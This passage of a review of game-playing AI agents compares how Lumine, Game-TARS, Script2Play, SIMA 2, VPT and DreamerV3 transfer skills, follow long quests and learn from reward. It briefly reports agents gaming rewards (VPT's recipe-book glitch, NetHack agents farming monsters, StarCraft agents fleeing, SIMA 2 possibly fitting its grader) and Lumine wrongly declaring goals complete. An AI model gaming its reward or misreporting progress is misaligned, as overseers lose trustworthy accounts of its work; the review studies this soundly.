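| Lumine | A vision-language model, then 1,731 hours of human play in Genshin Impact and smaller labelled sets | No | First missions of Wuthering Waves in 107 minutes (new human players: 101) |
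| NitroGen | 40,000 hours of public video | No | 0.06 out of 1 on five small 3D games |
| Yue and colleagues' model | More than 8,300 hours of human play, with a policy network that started from random weights | No | 0.04 on the same five games |
| Script2Play | A vision-language model, then 150 hours of scripted play in Minecraft and 41 generated games | No | 0.64 on the same five games |

The copycat problem also appeared in Game-TARS. In its recordings, over 90% of actions repeated the previous one. The Game-TARS team kept idle frames, which VPT's developers had deleted, because players sometimes need to wait. Instead, they halved the weight of each further repetition in the training loss. This lowered the model's overall accuracy at predicting actions from 59% to 47%, but raised its accuracy from 12% to 39% on steps where the action changed. Its success rate in Minecraft combat rose from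 15% to 22%, with smaller gains on other tasks.

### Generating games to train a player

In Script2Play, researchers describe a skill, such as jumping over gaps while avoiding lasers, to a coding agent that runs on the language model Claude Opus 5.5. The agent writes a training game, a program that checks for success, and a scripted teacher. The teacher can read hidden information, such as the exact positions of enemies, but it plays with a mouse and keyboard. The student, a model with four billion parameters, gets only the picture and the instruction, and learns by behavioural cloning from the teacher's successful attempts.

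The games include pairs of tasks that share a scene but have different goals, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones. An agent that ignores the instruction, as Fang and colleagues found robot models tend to do, will therefore often fail.

Liu and colleagues also trained the same model on 8.7 hours of either scripted Minecraft play or recordings of Baker and colleagues' contractors, with matched amounts for each task. On tasks left out of training, the model trained on scripted play led by 10 to 18 percentage points at all five checkpoints. A model trained on 40.4 hours of human play did better in menus but fell behind overall once the scripted-play model had made two passes through its data. Scripted play can therefore be a useful source of demonstrations, and sometimes a better one than human recordings. It still relied on knowledge from the people who chose the skills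 and from the coding agent that wrote the teachers.

### Does experience in other games help?

Evidence from Game-TARS suggests that training on more varied data helps an agent, at least in a game it already knows. Adding a large amount of gameplay from other games raised the agent's success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. Adding general images and text, along with recordings of agents doing other computer work, raised it to 72%. The extra data also meant more training, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

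Game-TARS beat GPT-5 on average in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, and beat the best of at least four human newcomers in two of four browser games. It had never played any of these games before. The browser games paused while the model worked out its next action, a pause the human players did not need. These results show that the agent can play unfamiliar games, but not how much its game training helped, because they do not include the same model without that training.

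Liu and colleagues' skill experiment is a better test. They trained the same model for the same number of steps on different groups of generated games, then tested each version on three unfamiliar games built with another engine. The table shows scores out of 1.

| Training games | Shooting monsters | Obstacle course | Surviving by dodging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat only | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Running and jumping only | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
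| Dodging only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Combat and dodging | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| None (random actions) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Skills transferred to a new game when the training covered that kind of skill, and hardly at all when it did not. More varied training could help or hurt. Adding dodging games improved the agent's shooting, but agents that had learned to run and jump kept moving forward in the dodging game and fell sooner. As with VPT's stone pickaxes, a habit that suited the training data was wrong for the new task.

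The new games may also resemble the training games fairly closely. Liu and colleagues chose the skills partly by surveying the tasks in public benchmarks. Their combat training games include "Line defense" and "Center defense", and two of the four ViZDoom maps are called "Defend the Line" and "Defend the Center". The agent had not played the new games, but its developers had a good idea of what such tests require.

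Training on a large amount of play did not guarantee transfer. In three of the five small games, Yue and colleagues' model averages 0.03, the same as random actions, and NitroGen averages 0.06. Yue and colleagues had tested their model only on games in its training data, and it could play the simple ones well. NitroGen learned to use a gamepad, which may put it at a disadvantage in games designed for a keyboard.

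The pretrained model an agent is built on also seems to matter. Liu and colleagues' comparison includes three versions of another agent, GameScaling, each trained on 1,600 hours of human play. The version with 9 billion parameters scored 0.36 on the five games, compared with 0.17 for the 0.8-billion version and 0.14 for the 2-billion version. The gap is uncertain because scores varied widely between episodes.

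Training only on Minecraft helped little in these games. A version of Script2Play trained only on Minecraft scored 0.03, and OpenHA, which learned from human Minecraft play, scored 0.02. But training on one game can be enough when the next is similar. Lumine, which was trained on Genshin Impact, played the first missions of Wuthering Waves almost as quickly as new human players. The two games have much the same controls, combat and quests. Wuthering Waves came out after the training data for Lumine's base model ended, so Lumine could not have learned about it beforehand.

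### Five hours of quests

Lumine has completed longer tasks than the other agents. It first trained by imitating people playing Genshin Impact, and picked up skills more readily than goals. After a fight, for example, it often walked on without opening the treasure chest it had just unlocked. Training on another 200 hours of play with instructions largely fixed this. A final 15 hours of play with written reasoning taught it to write down a thought when it needs a new goal. During a mission, the program gives it one instruction, to complete the main storyline, and its latest thought then replaces that instruction as the current goal.

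To test whether these thoughts help, the developers divided the first act of the story into five parts and had each version attempt every part three times. Lumine completed 14 of its 15 attempts. The version without reasoning completed 10, and often lost track of the quest after stopping for a puzzle or a fight. Removing recent frames had an even larger effect, reducing completions to eight with reasoning and one without. The differences are consistent, though the number of attempts is small.

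Lumine finished the first act in 56 minutes, compared with 53 for experienced players and 78 for newcomers. This act was in all of its training data except the instructions, so the result is partly a test of memory. The next two acts were in the recordings of ordinary play but not in the reasoning data. Lumine completed them in 4.7 hours, compared with 3.6 for experienced players. It also completed the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which has turn-based combat and which it had never played.

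These results show that an agent can transfer the ability to follow a long quest, but the games provide much of the direction. In Genshin Impact, a golden marker on the screen shows where to go next. Minecraft has no marker pointing to a diamond. Lumine's failures show how much it relied on this help:

- When several markers appeared at once, it went back and forth between them.
- When a wall blocked the direct route, it often began a detour, forgot why and returned to the wall. It can look back over only four seconds of play, apart from its written thoughts.
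- In a region it had never seen, it turned off quest tracking by mistake. It tried to turn it back on, wrongly concluded that it had succeeded and closed the menu. It then wandered for about two hours before reopening the menu, restoring the marker and finishing the mission.

In the last case, Lumine eventually found the problem and went back to the quest, but a person who noticed the missing marker would probably have checked the menu much sooner. Of the 593 thoughts Lumine wrote during the first act, 8.8% contained errors, and one of the most common errors was stating that a goal was complete when it wasn't.

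The other agents provide less evidence about long tasks. SIMA 2 played the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game it had not practised, but a person gave it instructions throughout. *SIMA 2* reports that the agent still struggles with very long tasks that require it to reason through many steps and check whether it has met a goal. Game-TARS can keep a written record of more than 2,000 steps, but two of its four browser-game tests lasted only 20 seconds.

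Script2Play has no memory, because it chooses each action from the current picture alone. In ViZDoom it scored 22.9 against Game-TARS's 15.2 at defending a line, but only 4.1 against 10.0 on one of the two maps where it had to search for enemies. On both search maps the agent also has to find health and ammunition, although its instruction is only to kill enemies. STEVE-1 had a similar weakness with planks.

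### Does reinforcement learning still add something?

Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved a cloned Minecraft agent even on tasks it had not practised. Its contribution to the multi-game agents is less clear. *SIMA 2* compares the agent before and after reinforcement learning on tests of code, maths and science, but not on games. Liu and colleagues list Game-TARS among the agents that used reinforcement learning, but the "reinforcement fine-tuning" described in *Game-TARS* improves imitation without trial and error in a game. The model writes a possible thought and predicts an action, and the program keeps the thought if the action matches what the human player did.

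Good demonstrations can make up for a lack of reinforcement learning, at least on short tasks. Liu and colleagues trained Script2Play to imitate scripted Minecraft play, starting from the same base model as HiSTEVE, which used both human play and reinforcement learning. Script2Play completed 45.9% of tasks, and HiSTEVE completed 37.4%. The two also learned from different amounts and kinds of data, and nobody has tested whether reinforcement learning would improve Script2Play.

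The best evidence that practice still helps comes from SIMA 2's later training in ASKA, which used no human play from that game. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. The agent already had Gemini's knowledge and the skills it had copied from people in other games, although DeepMind calls the process learning new skills from scratch.

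SIMA 2 at first reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. However, the same model scored both the practice and the test, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what that model rewards, much as VPT exploited the recipe-book glitch. The developers had checked the scoring model against human preferences, but only on a small set of videos.

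A separate test is more convincing because it measured progress in the game. A person guided the agent through ASKA's opening stages, one instruction at a time. After practising tasks chosen by Gemini, the agent got much further than it had before and built a shelter within an hour. It learned new skills from the practice, such as using ASKA's unusual crafting menu, but the person still decided what it should do next.

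DeepMind also had SIMA 2 practise in Genie 3, a world model that generates scenes an agent can move around in. The agent practised tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. It was then tested in natural scenes, on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom, and its scores rose on most of them. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, practice also helped with tasks the agent had not practised. But these tests mainly involved finding and reaching one object, so they do not show whether such practice helps with goals that take many steps.

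## What kept each agent on course for thousands of actions?

An experienced player needs about 24,000 actions, or 20 minutes of play, to get a diamond. VPT and Dreamer 4 can look back over only seconds of play, and both, like DreamerV3, were trained with little weight on rewards more than a minute or two ahead. To act usefully for the full 20 minutes, these agents need something that keeps supplying the next step.

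### How much is a distant diamond worth?

Reinforcement learning multiplies a reward n actions away by γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. An agent that earned one point at every step forever would have a discounted total of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

An agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the factor that discounts future rewards at each step. DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 both use a γ of 0.997, which gives 333 steps, or 17 seconds. VPT uses 0.999, which gives 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but they lose value quickly.

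| Delay before the reward | Value left at 0.999 (VPT) | Value left at 0.997 (DreamerV3, Dreamer 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 333 actions (17 seconds) | 72% | 37% |
| 1,000 actions (50 seconds) | 37% | 5% |
| 2,790 actions (2.3 minutes), a person's median time to stone tools | 6% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 actions (8.3 minutes) | 0.005% | One part in 11 trillion |

The delay in the last row is realistic. Baker and colleagues note that people often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. VPT's successful runs had to be quicker, because its training episodes lasted only 12,000 actions in total.

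If only the diamond earned points, the best policy at any discount factor would be to get it as soon as possible, however small its discounted value. The discount matters when the agent also earns points for things it can reach sooner. Under VPT's rewards, one torch now is worth as much as a diamond two and a half minutes away. DreamerV3 loses 0.01 points for each heart of health lost, so keeping one heart now is worth as much as a diamond 77 seconds away. At the first tree, training therefore mostly strengthens actions that lead to the next few items.

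This may explain why VPT collected torches but rarely placed them. Placing a torch could pay off only through something the agent found later.

A single reward directly affects an even shorter stretch of play. At each step, VPT's algorithm calculates how much better or worse things turned out than the network had estimated:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ,

where r is the reward and V is the estimate of the reward still to come. It then credits an action with

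δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with λ = 0.95.

The weight on later terms falls to 37% after about 20 actions, or one second. An action taken a minute before the agent finds iron gets credit only if the estimate V had already started to rise, perhaps because the agent had entered a cave. V has to learn this link from earlier successes.

### How far back can the agents look?

VPT uses *attention*, a mechanism that picks out which earlier frames are relevant to the current decision. Each attention layer can reach back 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. Jucys and colleagues found that the trained agent, while working towards a diamond pickaxe, attended to the last four frames and several key frames from earlier in its six-second memory. They suggest that the key frames may help it act coherently, though attention alone does not show that those frames changed its actions.

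VPT may retain information for somewhat longer than six seconds. It has four attention layers, and the upper ones receive summaries of earlier frames that already contain information from frames further back. If each layer reaches back 128 frames, the four together could in principle carry information across about 26 seconds. It is unknown whether VPT retains information this way, and 26 seconds is still a small part of a diamond run.

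Dreamer 4 can use information from the previous 9.6 seconds. DreamerV3's running memory has no fixed limit, but Hafner and colleagues trained its world model on stretches of 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds, so it may have had little opportunity to learn to retain information for minutes.

The game removes much of the need for memory. An agent holding a stone pickaxe does not need to remember making it, because it can see the tool, which serves as a cue to look for iron. Once the agent has the iron, the new items are a cue to start smelting. A long run can thus consist of short behaviours, each of which changes the screen in a way that prompts the next.

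DreamerV3 can easily see its progress from its item counts, whereas VPT has to open a menu to check any items outside the row at the bottom of the screen. Neither the picture nor the item counts would show an agent where it passed a cave two minutes ago.

This arrangement works least well between the iron pickaxe and the diamond, because there are no milestones between them and the agent may dig for thousands of actions without getting a useful new item. VPT could rely on habits copied from human play, and Baker and colleagues saw it explore caves and dig in efficient patterns. They do not report how long it kept searching when it found nothing.

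### Where the direction comes from

| System | What supplies the next step | What keeps track of progress |
|---|---|---|
| VPT after reinforcement learning | Habits copied from players, reshaped by milestone rewards | The picture on the screen |
| DreamerV3 | Behaviour learned from milestone rewards | Item counts, including the highest count of each so far |
| Dreamer 4 | A fixed list of 25 prompts | Its place in the list, and the screen |
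| Mirror | Imagined video of the next moments, with a caption for the current step | A program that reads the inventory |
| Voyager | GPT-4's proposals | The inventory and lists of completed and failed tasks |
| JARVIS-1 | A language planner | The inventory and a store of plans that worked |

In VPT and DreamerV3, the trained network produces the whole sequence of actions itself during play. In the other four agents, a program outside the network helps continue the sequence. Hafner and colleagues list long-term memory and the automatic discovery of intermediate goals as future work for Dreamer 4.

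### Persistence, recovery and switching methods

Few experiments have directly tested these three signs of goal-directed behaviour.

| System | Persistence | Recovery | Switching methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT after reinforcement learning | Returned to crafting tables it had placed | Often mined with unsuitable tools after its pickaxe wore out | Burned old wooden pickaxes as fuel, perhaps copying players |
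| DreamerV3 | Not tested separately | Not tested; death ends the episode | Not tested |
| Dreamer 4 | Not tested without its prompts | Not reported | Not tested |
| Mirror | Repeats a step until it succeeds, helped by strong guidance | Its program restarts the list of steps after a death | Escaped a lava lake more often when it kept its memory of earlier deaths |
| Voyager | Drafts up to four programs per task | Repairs failed programs, but keeps its items when it dies | GPT-4 can rewrite the program |
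| JARVIS-1 | Resumes the search with a new pickaxe | Replaces worn-out pickaxes | The planner can change the plan, but nobody blocked the usual method as a test |

When the VPT agent died during training, it dropped everything and reappeared near its starting point, and the episode continued. Baker and colleagues did not reset the network's memory, so the agent could in principle take its death into account, but they published no figures on what it did next.

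Even if VPT lost its items and then made new tools, that would not clearly show that it had a lasting aim. An agent with no items near some trees is in much the same situation as a player starting a new game, and VPT learned from many such players, so it could chop wood and make tools out of habit. Going straight back to the dropped pickaxe would be better evidence of a goal. But VPT would probably have forgotten where the pickaxe was, so failing to return would not show that it lacked a goal, and the test would need an agent with a longer memory.

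### Did reward create the pursuit or select it?

Researchers disagree about whether training with rewards can create a new way of pursuing a goal or just makes action sequences more likely when the agent already had some tendency to perform them.

*AI Finds A Way* argues for the first view. In it, David Silver of DeepMind describes how AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Over 40 days it rediscovered the standard corner sequences people had developed, then dropped some in favour of its own.

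An agent that starts from human habits can still depart from them. Meta's Diplodocus plays a version of Diplomacy, a strategy game about rival European powers, without conversation. It had learned partly from human play, but as Germany, usually an army power, it built mainly ships. An expert player found this extremely unintuitive and very effective.

DreamerV3 is the best evidence in Minecraft that reward can create a sequence of steps. It started from random weights and had no recordings of people, so it had no learned sequence for the reward to select.

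Baker and colleagues' explanation of VPT is closer to the second view. They think the KL penalty preserved latent skills, such as smelting iron, until a reward could strengthen them. Without the penalty, the agent never progressed beyond the items its starting model could already make. The selection view predicts this result, although the learning rate also differed in that run.

For a simple case, the mathematics gives selection an exact meaning. Suppose an agent makes a single choice and training maximises its average reward R minus β times the KL penalty KL(π ‖ π_clone), the direction used for Dreamer 4. The best policy is then

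π(a) ∝ π_clone(a) exp(R(a) / β).

If the clone chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rarer one earns one more point, setting β to 0.3 multiplies the rarer action's odds by 28, so the agent chooses it 76% of the time. An action the clone never takes keeps a probability of zero, however much it earns. Dreamer 4 does not follow this formula exactly, because its training uses only whether a result exceeded the critic's estimate, and its network gives every action at least a tiny probability.

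A mixture of the two views fits VPT best, because reinforcement learning selected individual steps and built the long sequence from them. The early-game model had probably learned most of those steps, but it never made even a wooden pickaxe in tests, so complete diamond runs were almost certainly too rare for training to select. Milestone rewards made each step reliable in turn, which gave the agent more chances to try the next.

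The recipe-book glitch shows that reward can strengthen action sequences that serve no human purpose. Players may sometimes close the recipe book too early by accident, but they would hardly do so to get a crafting table that doesn't work. Reward made the agent do this regularly.

Mirror made iron pickaxes without any reward, so reward is not the only way to get long runs. Reward did produce a long sequence of actions in DreamerV3, but the agent earned a point for each of the 12 items on the way. This is good evidence that reward can make an agent pursue the next item on a list, but weaker evidence that it can make an agent pursue the diamond itself.

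### Rewarding only the diamond

Rewarding an agent only for the diamond would help to separate these possibilities, but none of the main diamond agents learned this way. Milani and colleagues report that the 2019 MineRL competition doubled the reward at each step and made the diamond worth four times the step before it.

Researchers have good reasons to expect an agent learning from scratch to fail if it is rewarded only for diamonds, though the reasons given here are arguments about difficulty rather than experimental results. According to *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021), diamonds are two to ten times rarer than other ores, and finding one by naive random exploration is practically impossible. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) adds that the algorithm would have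 to carry the reward back over many steps.

The closest experiment in Minecraft used the first version of Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent, which earned a reward only for getting the item it was asked for. But it also practised getting the earlier items as separate tasks, so the diamond was never its only source of reward.

The 2020 competition offered both kinds of reward for a simpler task, walking to a target. In one version, the agent earned 100 points on arrival and nothing before. In the other, it earned or lost points at every step as its distance to the target changed. These gains and losses add up to the agent's net progress, so walking in circles earns nothing. Such a reward is harder to design for the diamond task, because no simple distance measures how much closer two sticks bring an agent to a diamond.

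The dungeon game NetHack presents the same dilemma. Winning is so rare that rewarding it alone gives an agent nothing to learn from, according to *AI Finds A Way*. Researchers therefore often reward agents based on the game's score, which also counts monsters killed and gold collected. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

A final reward can work alone when it arrives often enough. In Go, nearly every game an agent plays against itself has a winner, so even a beginner has something to learn from. But such a reward doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. In early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents trained without intermediate rewards learned to run out of the area they controlled. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them.

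A practical diamond-only experiment could start with VPT's trained agent, which already finds diamonds often enough to learn from them, then remove every other reward and continue training. The discount factor would also have to rise to about 0.99992, so that at the start of a ten-minute episode, a reward at the end is still worth 37% of its full value. If the agent stopped collecting torches but kept making pickaxes, this would suggest that training had distinguished the items needed for a diamond from those that only earned reward. If it forgot how to make the early tools, it had probably depended on the milestone rewards to maintain those skills.

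This experiment could not show that the diamond reward made the agent start pursuing diamonds, because the agent would already have learned the steps from the milestone rewards. Testing that would require training DreamerV3 from random weights with the diamond as its only reward, and the agent would probably never find one.
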